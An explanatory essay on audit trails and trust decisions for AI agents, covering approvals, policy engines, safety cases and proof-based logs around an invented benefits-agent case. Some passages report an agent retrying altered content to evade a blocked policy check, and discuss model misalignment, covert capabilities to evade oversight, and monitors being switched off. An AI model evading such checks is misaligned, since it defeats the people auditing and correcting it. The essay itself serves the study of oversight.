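# Explaining why an AI system was trusted: audit trails in government, healthcare, manufacturing and autonomous systems

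## What a trust decision is and what explaining one requires

An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, under whose authority and on what basis. Auditors and courts relied on such records long before computers, and they matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems now take actions as well as make predictions and write text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, with limited supervision. A trust decision is a decision to let an AI system act, or to act on its output. Someone or something makes one before an agent stops a payment or moves a robot arm, and the people affected may later want to know why. Lawmakers have begun to require records that could help explain these decisions. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events,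 with duties that start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

### One pause, three decisions

In an invented case, a benefits agency runs an agent overnight to check housing payments against other public records. At 2:14 on a Tuesday morning, the agent finds that one tenant's address in a landlord register differs from the address on the claim, and it calls the software tool that pauses the payment. At 8:40, a caseworker opens the list of the night's pauses and lets this one stand. On Friday the rent does not arrive, and the tenant phones to ask why.

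(Nobody should take this for current British practice. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions stated, in the written answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The answer does not go into indirect uses.)

Three different decisions lie behind the tenant's question. Eight months earlier, the agency's board approved the agent for this work. An approval is an institution's decision that people may use a system for a purpose. At 2:14, when no one at the agency was awake, a policy engine, the software component that decides whether to allow a request, checked the agent's request against its rules and granted it. A grant covers one request or action at one moment. At 8:40, the caseworker relied on the agent. Reliance is a person's acceptance of a system's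 output or action. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives a medical example of reliance, a physician who accepts a medical AI's prediction.

An approval, a permission grant and a user's confirmation can easily exist without one another. If the board approved the agent only for flagging mismatches, but the engineer who set up its account also gave it permission to pause payments, every pause has a valid grant but no approval. Zhao and colleagues give a teaching example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no grant on record covering that email. The click doesn't count as one, since such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization",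 according to a draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues cite. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the firm's claim.

### Six questions

An explanation that would satisfy the tenant, or a tribunal hearing the tenant's complaint, has to answer six questions.

| Question | An answer in the housing case |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, in a particular version, under its own account |
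| For whom? | The agency's payments team, which ordered the nightly run |
| Under what authority? | The board's approval, and the rule that let this request through |
| On what evidence did someone give that authority? | The test results and legal advice that the board had before it |
| Who could have intervened? | A night duty officer, if there was one; the caseworker at 8:40 |
| What would have changed the outcome? | A matching address, perhaps, or a rule requiring a phone call first |

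It is easy to identify who acted, but this is not much use without also knowing the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acted. There may be several intermediaries between the agent and its principal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record naming only the last party to act is not enough to establish whose authority was behind the action.

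Public bodies seem to do worst on authority and the evidence for it. Andrews (2022) writes in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that many government systems produce outputs without recording the legal rules and the data behind them, so staff have to work out a decision again by hand when someone challenges it. Andrews asserts this from an Australian perspective and doesn't measure it.

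Answering the question about intervention requires a record of the interventions themselves, not just a list of supervisors. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The record includes both events but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent tried again with altered content, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from a successful evasion of the rules.

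The question of what would have changed the outcome differs in kind from the other five. A log alone does not establish a cause, and nobody can record in advance everything that might have gone differently, so someone has to compute the answer or run the case again.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues for a different list, with ten questions. Each is included because, if it went unanswered, a reader could no longer explain, bound, re-derive or challenge the decision. One of them, what a status does *not* establish, is missing from the table and worth adding. Brandes observes that people read "accepted" as "true" and "released" as "cleared for any use". In the same way, "paused" could become "suspected of fraud" as the tenant's file moves between offices.

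### The output and the permission

Suppose the agency's engineers can fully explain the mismatch. The register's entry was newer, and the flat number differed by one digit. The tenant now knows why the model raised a flag, but not why the agency lets a flat number stop someone's rent overnight without a phone call. Explaining a model's output addresses a different complaint from explaining why people allowed the model to produce that output or act on it. The first explanation comes from the model, and the second from minutes, contracts, access rules and staff instructions.

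Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for examining the organisational part of an automated decision. They argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose an organisation chose for it or in assumptions its designers never checked. Their approach comes from English administrative law, where a court generally asks whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether the result was right. A court can find out whether irrelevant information entered a decision by looking at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what data it was given for that decision, without needing to understand how the model works. Their scheme therefore calls for records at twelve steps, from procurement to audit and disclosure. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people in charge never think to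 record the organisational part.

This seems right but incomplete. The two explanations overlap, because how the model works can be evidence bearing on the permission. If the board approved the agent because of its test results, then the evidence for the agent's authority is partly evidence about the model. And if a model's score triggered the pause, nobody can tell the tenant what would have changed the outcome without knowing something about how the score responds to its inputs.

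Brandes adopts the view that an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. The tenant on the phone is probably asking for both.

### Log, trace, trail, explanation

A log is a time-ordered set of recorded events. The agency's log for that night might hold one line about the tenant, with a time, a payment number and the word "paused". An execution trace is a more detailed record of a single run, listing the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results in order. Here it would include the claim the agent read, the register's reply and the call to the pause tool. Neither includes anything about the board, which met eight months earlier and kept its records on paper.

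An audit trail links these pieces so that a reader can go from the pause back to the version of the rule that let it through, from the rule to the board minutes that record the system's approval, and forward to the caseworker's click at 8:40. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and training manuals. A log contains only records from the system, while an audit trail needs both kinds and the links between them, which an organisation can most easily forget to make.

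The explanation is an answer that one person gives another, drawn from the audit trail if there is one. It can be false even when the trail is accurate, and it can leave out the reason for the decision. EU law obliges online platforms to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes sampled 25 such statements, each from a different platform, from the EU's public database. Most gave the rule and the result, but 18 had no free text giving a reason why the item fell under the rule; on a stricter reading, 24 did not. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work, with no second human coder, so the exact counts are uncertain.

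### Warranted trust

The discussion so far concerns trust that someone gave, whether or not the system deserved it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness using the idea of a contract, meaning some stated behaviour that a person expects of a system. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in that respect and accept being vulnerable to what it does, so trust requires that the person sees some risk.

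Trust is then warranted if the model's trustworthiness *causes* it. This requires more than trust in a model that happens to be trustworthy. In the paper's example, a well-funded product has both a polished interface and an accurate model, and a user trusts it because of the interface. That trust is unwarranted, even though the model is accurate, because it would have been just as strong had the model been bad. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure how much people trust the system, change how good the system is (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with an oracle), and measure trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

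To apply the test to the caseworker, the agency would quietly swap the matching model for a worse one and count how many overnight pauses the caseworker then overturns. If the number does not change, the caseworker's acceptance never depended on the model's quality. The audit trail of an ordinary night would not reveal this, because it would show the same click at 8:40 whether or not the caseworker's acceptance depended on the model's quality.

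The account does not fit all three forms of trust decision equally well. It treats trust as an attitude, whereas a trust decision is an act, and a caseworker with two hundred pauses to clear may let one stand without believing anything about it. A policy engine has no attitudes, so the warrant for anything it grants can only come from the people who wrote the rules. (Jacovi and colleagues also use "reliance" rather than "trust" for tools to which nobody attributes intent, such as a stool one expects to hold.) The account fits the board's approval best. A board usually goes by test results, which on this theory warrant trust only so far as the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle. The board must also name the contract, because trusting an agent to find address mismatches is very different from trusting it to know when a tenant has moved, and a single approval could easily be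 taken to cover both.

### Accountability, and the argument for keeping records

The word "accountability" is often used loosely in this field. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives it a narrow sense that has become standard. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal or even unpleasant, but they must be possible, or the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency is also not enough, because putting the agency's whole log on a public website would not make any particular body responsible for reading it.

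In the housing case the forum might be a tribunal, an ombudsman, an auditor or parliament, and each would want different things from the record. The actor is harder to identify. It can hardly be the agent, which has no obligations and nothing to lose. That leaves the board, the engineer, the vendor and the caseworker, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any single member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Only the last of these requires knowing who did what, which is one reason the form of the record matters.

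With that definition in place, the argument for audit trails runs as follows.

1. Accountability needs an account.
2. An account needs evidence made at the time of the decision.
3. The actor's later memory is not enough.
4. The evidence made at the time is true, and complete enough for the purpose.
5. There is a forum that will use it and can act on what it finds.

Therefore organisations that let AI systems act should keep audit trails. People usually state only the first three of the five premises. The first is true by Bovens's definition, but the other four need testing.

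Nian and colleagues defend the slogan that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. That definition makes the slogan nearly true by definition, and it leaves out any forum or consequences. The slogan therefore cannot count as evidence for the argument above.

On the second premise, the law is a better guide to what courts demand than to what is strictly necessary. As Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that a court should judge an agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted; the agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. Brandes's own reason is that a record written afterwards may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. English law is less strict about reasons. Cobbe and colleagues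 note that public bodies there have no general duty to give them, and courts review the process instead, though they still need something to review. There is also some evidence against the strongest form of the premise. Nian and colleagues found in controlled experiments that investigators can partly recover information about responsibility even where the usual logs are missing. The recovery is only partial, but it shows that the "needs" in the premise is an empirical claim, which depends on how much a later reconstruction loses.

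The third premise looks strong. In August 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some people's benefit payments. Two days earlier, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), the responsible minister had told Parliament that this had not happened, and the prime minister had given the same assurance the week before. The cause was a paperwork backlog, and nothing suggests that AI was to blame, but the episode shows how little evidence a forum has when it must rely on an actor's word. The problem is worse with an overnight agent, because nobody at the agency has even a mistaken memory of what happened at 2:14. If someone asks the agent on Friday, it will generate a new answer, and the value of that answer as evidence is a separate question.

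The fourth premise is the most doubtful. When Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought it a change for the better. But 23 reported that employees had pushed back against it or tried to evade it. One described people making mass changes to data to fit their performance targets, then reverting them after the audit. These are self-reports from a paid online panel about algorithmic systems in general, so they show that resistance and evasion happen but do not give a rate for agents.

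Automated checks catch only some of the defects in a decision record. Brandes planted 164 defects, one at a time, in three made-up decision records and ran a standard format check on each result. The check caught all 51 records that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which included records with key answers left blank. A false record passed that check and three stricter ones. Detecting a false record requires evidence from outside it, ideally a second record written by someone else, which is why the mail gateway matters so much in the case of the unapproved email.

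The fifth premise has the least to do with technology. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a record alone provides answerability, and that accountability begins only when the explanation can lead to correction, remedy or sanction. The tenant's tribunal might follow the trail to the end and find that the board had approved the agent only for flagging. If the tribunal cannot order the payment restored, and the agency goes on pausing other people's rent the following night, nobody has been held accountable, even though the trail worked perfectly.

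## How institutions approve an AI system and record their reasons

A tribunal that followed the audit trail back from the tenant's missing rent would reach a board meeting held eight months earlier. How the board approved the agent, and how much of its reasoning it wrote down, would determine what the tribunal could learn from that meeting. A regulator clearing a medical device and a state issuing a permit for driverless taxis work under quite different laws, but careful approval processes usually follow the same steps.

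Someone first defines the use precisely enough to test, such as "compare the address on a claim with the landlord register, and pause the payment if they differ" rather than "help with housing payments." Staff or outside assessors then gather evidence about how the system performs in that use and state the remaining risk, which is the harm they still expect with the safeguards in place. A named person with the power to refuse accepts that risk for the institution and sets conditions and a date or event that ends the approval.

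The statement of remaining risk is easy to skip. Suppose the agency had tested its agent on old cases, and 8 of the 400 pauses it proposed (2%) were wrong. At that rate, thirty pauses a night would mean about four wrongly paused payments a week, and two hundred would mean four every night. With a sample of 400, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. If the board records that "testing was satisfactory", it has accepted all of this risk, perhaps without noticing. Recording "we accept up to eight wrongful pauses a week" would let a tribunal ask why the board chose that limit.

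### Authorization to operate

A US federal agency needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before it runs an information system, whether or not the system uses AI. Butler and Douglas, in their field guide to the process for software teams, describe an ATO as a senior official's decision to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The method comes from the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency prepares, categorises the system by how much damage a failure could do, and selects controls (safeguards such as encryption or limits on who may log in). It then puts the controls in place, has assessors check them, decides whether to authorize the system, and monitors it for as long as it runs.

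One person, the authorizing official, makes the decision. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), this is the chief information officer, and CMS gives "organizational accountability" as the purpose of the step. The official works from a package of documents. A security and privacy plan describes the system, its boundaries and its controls. An assessment report records what the assessors tested and what failed. A plan of action and milestones lists the known weaknesses and a date for fixing each, and an executive summary summarizes the package. The official then signs a document stating the decision, its conditions, an end date or review interval, and any events that should reopen the decision.

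An outsider with these papers can find out who accepted which risk, and when. But the papers don't show whether an AI system's output is good enough for the job, because the official judges only security and privacy risk. An agency could hold a valid ATO for a matching agent that was wrong half the time, as long as the agent was secure.

### A safety case for the housing agent

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in rail, defence and nuclear power have written them for decades. An ATO package and a safety case may draw on the same test results, but in a safety case engineers also state which result supports which claim and what they have assumed.

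The top claim for the housing agent might be that it can be allowed to pause payments overnight when addresses don't match, because it will very rarely leave an eligible tenant without rent. A small, invented case for that claim could look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom pauses a payment wrongly | Trial on old cases: 8 of 400 pauses wrong | New claims resemble the old ones | A month with more than 4% of pauses wrong |
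| A caseworker reverses wrongful pauses before rent is due | In the trial, caseworkers reversed 7 of the 8 | Caseworkers have time to open each file | More than fifty pauses a night, or a fall in reversals |
| The agent can pause payments but do nothing worse | An engineer's check of its account's permissions | Nobody widens the permissions later | Any logged action other than a pause |

Safety engineers call the findings in the last column defeaters. Multiplying the error rates in the first two rows gives the share of pauses that leave an eligible tenant without rent. If 2% of pauses are wrong and caseworkers miss one in eight of those, that share is 0.25%, or about one pause a fortnight at thirty pauses a night.

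The tenant's missing rent is consistent with the safety case, which predicted roughly one such tenant every two weeks. The tenant's complaint is with the board for accepting that rate, or perhaps with the assumption about caseworkers' time. If the caseworker had two hundred pauses to clear that morning, the agency was operating outside the conditions the safety case assumed, and someone should have stopped the nightly run or gone back to the board.

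AI developers have begun to publish similarly structured arguments about their most capable models. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed. Another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report then lists limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

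Much of the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities. The fact that nobody has seen any serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there isn't any if the models can't hide it, but very weak evidence if they can.

### Reasons that expire

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

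When an institution judges an AI system to be low-risk, the most important thing to record is why, because whoever inherits the file needs the reason to know what to watch. A model can be low-risk because it couldn't do much damage if it tried, or because it has no tendency to try and monitors would catch it if it did. A more capable successor removes the first reason but may leave the second intact. The second can fail for other reasons, for instance if an engineer switches the monitor off.

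In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic said it thought its model Claude Mythos Preview was better aligned than any of its predecessors. It still judged the model riskier because it could do more.

An approval based on an AI system's limited capabilities can become outdated quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measured length by how long a skilled person would need, mostly on software tasks. An authorization to operate (ATO) has commonly lasted three years, which on that trend is ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand. Even a one-year approval would span a factor of ten. These factors shouldn't be read as increases in risk, because the length of a software task is only a rough proxy for the ability to cause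 harm or evade oversight. They do suggest that a fixed expiry date is a poor way to end an approval granted because the system isn't capable enough to do either. Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so that reason could stop being true without anyone noticing.

The alternative is to tie the approval to what has changed. In a review of an earlier Anthropic assessment, METR (2025) recounts that the company argued its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. By April 2026 Anthropic was more cautious, warning that its assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", since alignment is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training. Either approach can work if someone can check whether a new model falls inside the scope. In the housing case, the permissions check would probably remain valid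 for a new version of the matching model, but the evidence from the 400 old cases would no longer apply, even if the new version were better, because nobody would have measured how often it was wrong.

### An approval with the doubts on file

One of the best-documented approvals of a doubtful system was for a cloud service, not an AI system. FedRAMP is a US government programme that vets cloud services once so that each agency doesn't have to. In December 2024 it authorized GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed the decision from internal memos, emails, logs and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

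The Justice Department had approved GCC High for its own use by early 2020. The product went to FedRAMP that April, and reviewers there asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They never received any they thought adequate. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a new team, which finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still granted the authorization on December 26, but it attached conditions and noted in a cover report that the package carried unknown risks.

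These records let outsiders see why FedRAMP approved the product. The reviewers had not changed their minds about it. Their summary, which ProPublica obtained, gave as the reason that a refusal would affect the several agencies that had already adopted the product. The rules had let agencies deploy it during the review, so refusal became more disruptive with each year of delay. The minutes also show that at a meeting in December 2023, Microsoft's representative told FedRAMP that it "should essentially just accept" the findings of the Justice Department and of the outside assessor. FedRAMP's approval did not depend on whether the product was secure, so it was not warranted trust as Jacovi and colleagues define the term.

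The reviewers' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and the records do not establish that it was insecure. Microsoft stands by the product, says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and blames FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. It acknowledges that the security plan it gave the Justice Department omitted the engineers in China who helped maintain the department's systems, but says it told officials about them in other ways. A Justice Department employee said officials there learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting. Most of this was not public until journalists saw the internal papers.

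Something similar may be happening with an AI system, although much less of the record is public. Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the US defence secretary to object to the Pentagon's reported decision to give the AI company xAI access to classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP. Because these concerns came from outside the agency that approved the system, someone who could read only the Pentagon's file might never see them.

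### Paperwork after the fact

Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, told ProPublica that the FedRAMP process was "security theater". His criticism reflects a general objection to everything described so far, that people decide first and then write the approval file to justify the decision.

Several cases support this. Agencies had used GCC High for more than four years before FedRAMP authorized it. In 2025, the White House directed the GSA's leadership to put xAI on its list of approved vendors, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, which cites documents that Wired obtained. A GSA team later found that the company's model, Grok, had what a press report in the AI Incident Database called a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The GSA replied that it had followed established procedures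 and was keeping Grok on its list. Safety cases can have the same problem. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

I don't think this makes the files worthless, and the GCC High papers are odd evidence for that view, since they record reasons against approval. The files become less reliable when the conclusion is already fixed, because people then look for evidence that supports it, and a reader can't see what they didn't look for.

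Outside review helps with that if the reviewer is really independent. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that one catastrophic risk was "very low". METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so the criticism seems to have led to revisions. The terms of such reviews vary. For the October review of the misalignment claims, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

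FedRAMP's outside assessors had a clearer conflict of interest, since the company under review hires and pays them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of these firms had privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet. If the reviewer's account is right, the assessors kept the most useful evidence out of their official reports.

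Defeaters work differently, because they bind the authors themselves. If the housing agency writes down in advance that 4% of pauses being wrong would overturn its case, and then carries on at 6%, its own file is evidence against it. But authors can choose defeaters they never expect to meet or to measure. The agency would find out its error rate only by paying to investigate pauses that no tenant had complained about.

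Triggers for reassessment are needed because an approval that was sound when given may not stay sound. METR (2026) argues in a June progress report for assessing a whole company periodically, at least for risks from misalignment, instead of the current practice of assessing a single model at release. But people can disagree about whether a trigger has fired. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It is hard to measure how much AI has sped up a company's research, and the company has an interest in the answer. Triggers such as "more than fifty pauses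 a night" or "any new version of the model" leave much less room for disagreement, and a policy engine could enforce either one by refusing the agent's requests until the board had met again.

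## How software grants or refuses a request, and how its reasons are computed

The board that approved the housing agent met once, but the policy engine decides every time the agent tries to pause a payment, usually while the agency's staff are asleep. Because the engine works from written rules and stored data, someone can in principle recompute its decisions, which should make them easier to explain than the board's. Whether anyone can do so in practice depends on the kind of rules the agency uses and how much information it keeps.

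### The parts of a zero trust system

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, sets out a widely cited design. "Zero trust" means that a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the organisation's own network, since an attacker may already be there. The housing agent must therefore pass the same kind of check as an unknown laptop.

Three components handle the agent's request. The policy enforcement point sits between the agent and the payment system and holds the request while the policy engine decides whether to grant it. The policy administrator carries out the decision by signaling the enforcement point to open or close the connection, and it issues any token (a digital pass) the agent needs for the session.

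A connection can stay open for many actions, and Rose and colleagues let each organisation decide when the engine must check again, for example after a fixed time or when the agent asks for something new. If the housing agency checked only at the start of the nightly run, its log would hold one grant for the whole night and no decision about this tenant's payment. Suppose instead that the agency checks every pause.

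The engine decides by means of a "trust algorithm", which takes five kinds of input.

| Input | What it supplies | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | What the agent wants, and the software it is running | Pause this payment, from this version of the agent |
| Subject database | Who is asking, with what privileges and sometimes what history | The agent's account and its permission to pause |
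| Asset database | The expected state of the machine, for comparison with its observed state | Whether the server has its security updates |
| Resource requirements | The minimum conditions for using this resource | Pauses only from the agency's own servers |
| Threat intelligence | News of attacks and malicious software | A warning about stolen agency passwords |

None of these inputs concerns whether the tenant has really moved. The engine checks whether the agent may pause payments. A wrongful pause and a justified one can have identical inputs, so the tenant might not be able to learn from even a full explanation of the grant whether the pause was right. The agency could change that by adding a resource requirement, such as a phone call to the tenant first.

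A criteria-based algorithm grants a request only if it meets every condition listed for that resource. A score-based algorithm turns each input into a number, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is below the threshold, the algorithm may refuse the request or grant reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

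Algorithms can also be singular, evaluating each request alone, or contextual, taking into account what the same user or account has done recently. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so a singular algorithm may approve them all. The housing agency would need a contextual algorithm to enforce a limit of fifty pauses a night, because the algorithm would have to count earlier pauses.

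Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where an organisation can manage them. These algorithms are better at catching stolen accounts, but their decisions are harder to explain. The same request can succeed one day and fail the next because of other requests the tenant does not know about.

### A score worked through

Suppose the agency's engine uses a contextual, score-based algorithm with a threshold of 0.70. The numbers are invented, and a higher value always means more reason for trust.

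| Input | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent's account | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| State of the server | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Fit with the agent's usual behaviour | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Absence of current threats | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.73 |

The total exceeds 0.70, so the engine grants the pause. If the agent had behaved more unusually that night, lowering the behaviour value from 0.4 to 0.2, the total would have been 0.69 and the engine would have refused. The total would also have been 0.69 if a warning about stolen passwords had lowered the threat value to 0.1, with the behaviour value still at 0.4.

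Two engineers could give different reasons for the refusal that followed the warning without either being wrong. One compares the refusal with the earlier grant and names the warning, because nothing else changed. The other compares each input with a perfect score and names the unusual behaviour, which lowered the score by 0.12, while the warning lowered it by 0.09. The request would also have been granted with a slightly better server, since raising the server's value from 0.8 to 0.84 takes the total above 0.70. No single input is the only reason for the refusal, and a message to the agency's staff that names one leaves out the comparison used to choose it.

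The grant is no simpler to explain. Identity contributed about half of the 0.73 total but was not enough on its own. Even the threat input, which had the smallest weight, was necessary, because without its 0.05 the total would have been 0.68, too low to grant the request.

A single total score also lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, note that a compromised user, device or connection can do damage on its own. That is a reason to give each its own score and threshold. Doing so would also make refusals easier to explain, because the engine could at least report which of the three had failed.

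### Replaying the decision

To replay the grant at 2:14, the agency must have stored the input values, the weights, the threshold and the policy version. The stored values must be the ones the engine read, because someone may have updated the server since then. If the algorithm is contextual, the agency also needs the agent's recent history, or the summary of it that the engine used.

In the scheme that Bradatsch and colleagues propose, the engine recalculates the threshold for each request from the risk of granting access, and raises it if the data are sensitive or the network is under attack. A score of 0.73 could then pass at 2:14 and fail at 2:20. Their prototype took only 7% longer to decide than with a fixed threshold, so speed is not a strong objection. But each decision has a second set of inputs to store, which is easy to forget because the threshold looks like a constant.

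Rose and colleagues write that the engine logs each decision "as approved, or denied". A log that records only that word isn't enough to replay the decision. The weights may also be hard to get, since they can be part of a supplier's proprietary algorithm.

If the agency has kept everything the decision used, anyone can rerun it and change one value at a time to test its effect. A fixed set of rules gives the same answer on every run, while an agent may not. For the grant, the result is therefore an exact list of changes that would have altered the outcome.

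Replaying a decision can confirm that the score was calculated correctly, but it can't justify the weights and threshold. Bradatsch and colleagues found that much of the earlier research used fixed weights without saying where they came from, and thresholds without defining them. They collected 29 attributes that could count towards a score, from passwords to typing speed, and worked out how to weight them, but they leave the choice of weights to each organisation's security experts. Rose and colleagues expect a period of "tuning" after installation, when administrators adjust weights and thresholds because the system is refusing requests that it should allow. The threshold may therefore be 0.70 because the nightly run kept failing at 0.75. That may be a good reason, but if it was recorded at all, it will be in an engineer's change record, so the audit trail has to link to that record.

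### Proofs as log entries

An older line of research avoids scores and lets a computer check the reason for a grant. In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) started from a problem with digital certificates, which show who holds a cryptographic key but not whether the key can be trusted for a particular purpose. Each application had to determine this for itself, typically by looking up the holder's name in a list.

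Their system, PolicyMaker, attached permissions directly to keys. A company could state that a key may sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone, and for up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns. The signer's name and rank were irrelevant. The company could also rely on other parties to issue permissions within limits it set. PolicyMaker allowed a request if a chain led from the company's own policy to the requesting key and every condition along the chain was satisfied.

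That chain is already a kind of explanation. In *Evidence-based Audit*, Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008) observed that researchers had worked on protecting logs from tampering but had paid little attention to what a log should contain. They proposed that each entry include something like this chain, in the form of a proof, written in a formal logic, that the policy permitted the action.

The program requesting access builds the proof from the rules and signed statements, and submits it with the request. A small trusted component, the kernel, makes sure the proof is valid and records it. It then performs the operation and logs a signed receipt that links the request to its result. Finding a proof can take complicated software, but checking one is simple, so only the checker and the kernel have to be reliable.

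A proof for the housing agent's pause might, in plain words, contain these statements:

1. The agency says that an account may pause a payment if the payments manager has permitted it and the account has signed the request.
2. The payments manager says that the agent's account may pause payments when addresses differ.
3. The agent's account says: pause this payment.

These, and the fact that the addresses differ, imply that the agency allows the pause. An auditor can see whose authority was behind it. Suppose instead that the agency's rules also let the engineer who sets up accounts give this permission, and that the engineer did so although the board had approved the agent only for flagging. The pauses would still go through, but the engineer's signature would appear in the second line of every proof, so anyone who opened the log could see who had authorised them.

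Proofs can also contain irrelevant material. In one example from Vaughan and colleagues, the logged proof has signatures from two parties, B and C, but only B's remains after simplification, so B is accountable for the request. An administrator might want to know why C's unneeded signature was included, since it could point to a faulty program or to someone signing things they shouldn't. Vaughan and colleagues prove that simplification always ends and always gives the same result for a given proof, so two auditors can't simplify the same proof and blame different people.

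A valid proof shows that a decision followed the rules, but the rules may be wrong. Vaughan and colleagues imagine an administrator who adds a faulty rule to a file system, so that anyone allowed to read a file and add to the end of it can also overwrite its existing contents. The kernel would accept proofs that used this rule. But anyone who exploited the rule would leave a log entry containing it, so the administrator could find the rule and remove it. They also acknowledge practical problems, including the size of the proofs, expired or revoked signatures, and the lack of tools for searching such a log.

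A more serious limit on using proofs as explanations is that they show what authorized a grant but not what would have changed the outcome. A proof shows one route to a grant, and there may be others. If the payments manager and the director had both permitted the pauses, the proof might cite only the manager, even though withdrawing the manager's permission would have changed nothing.

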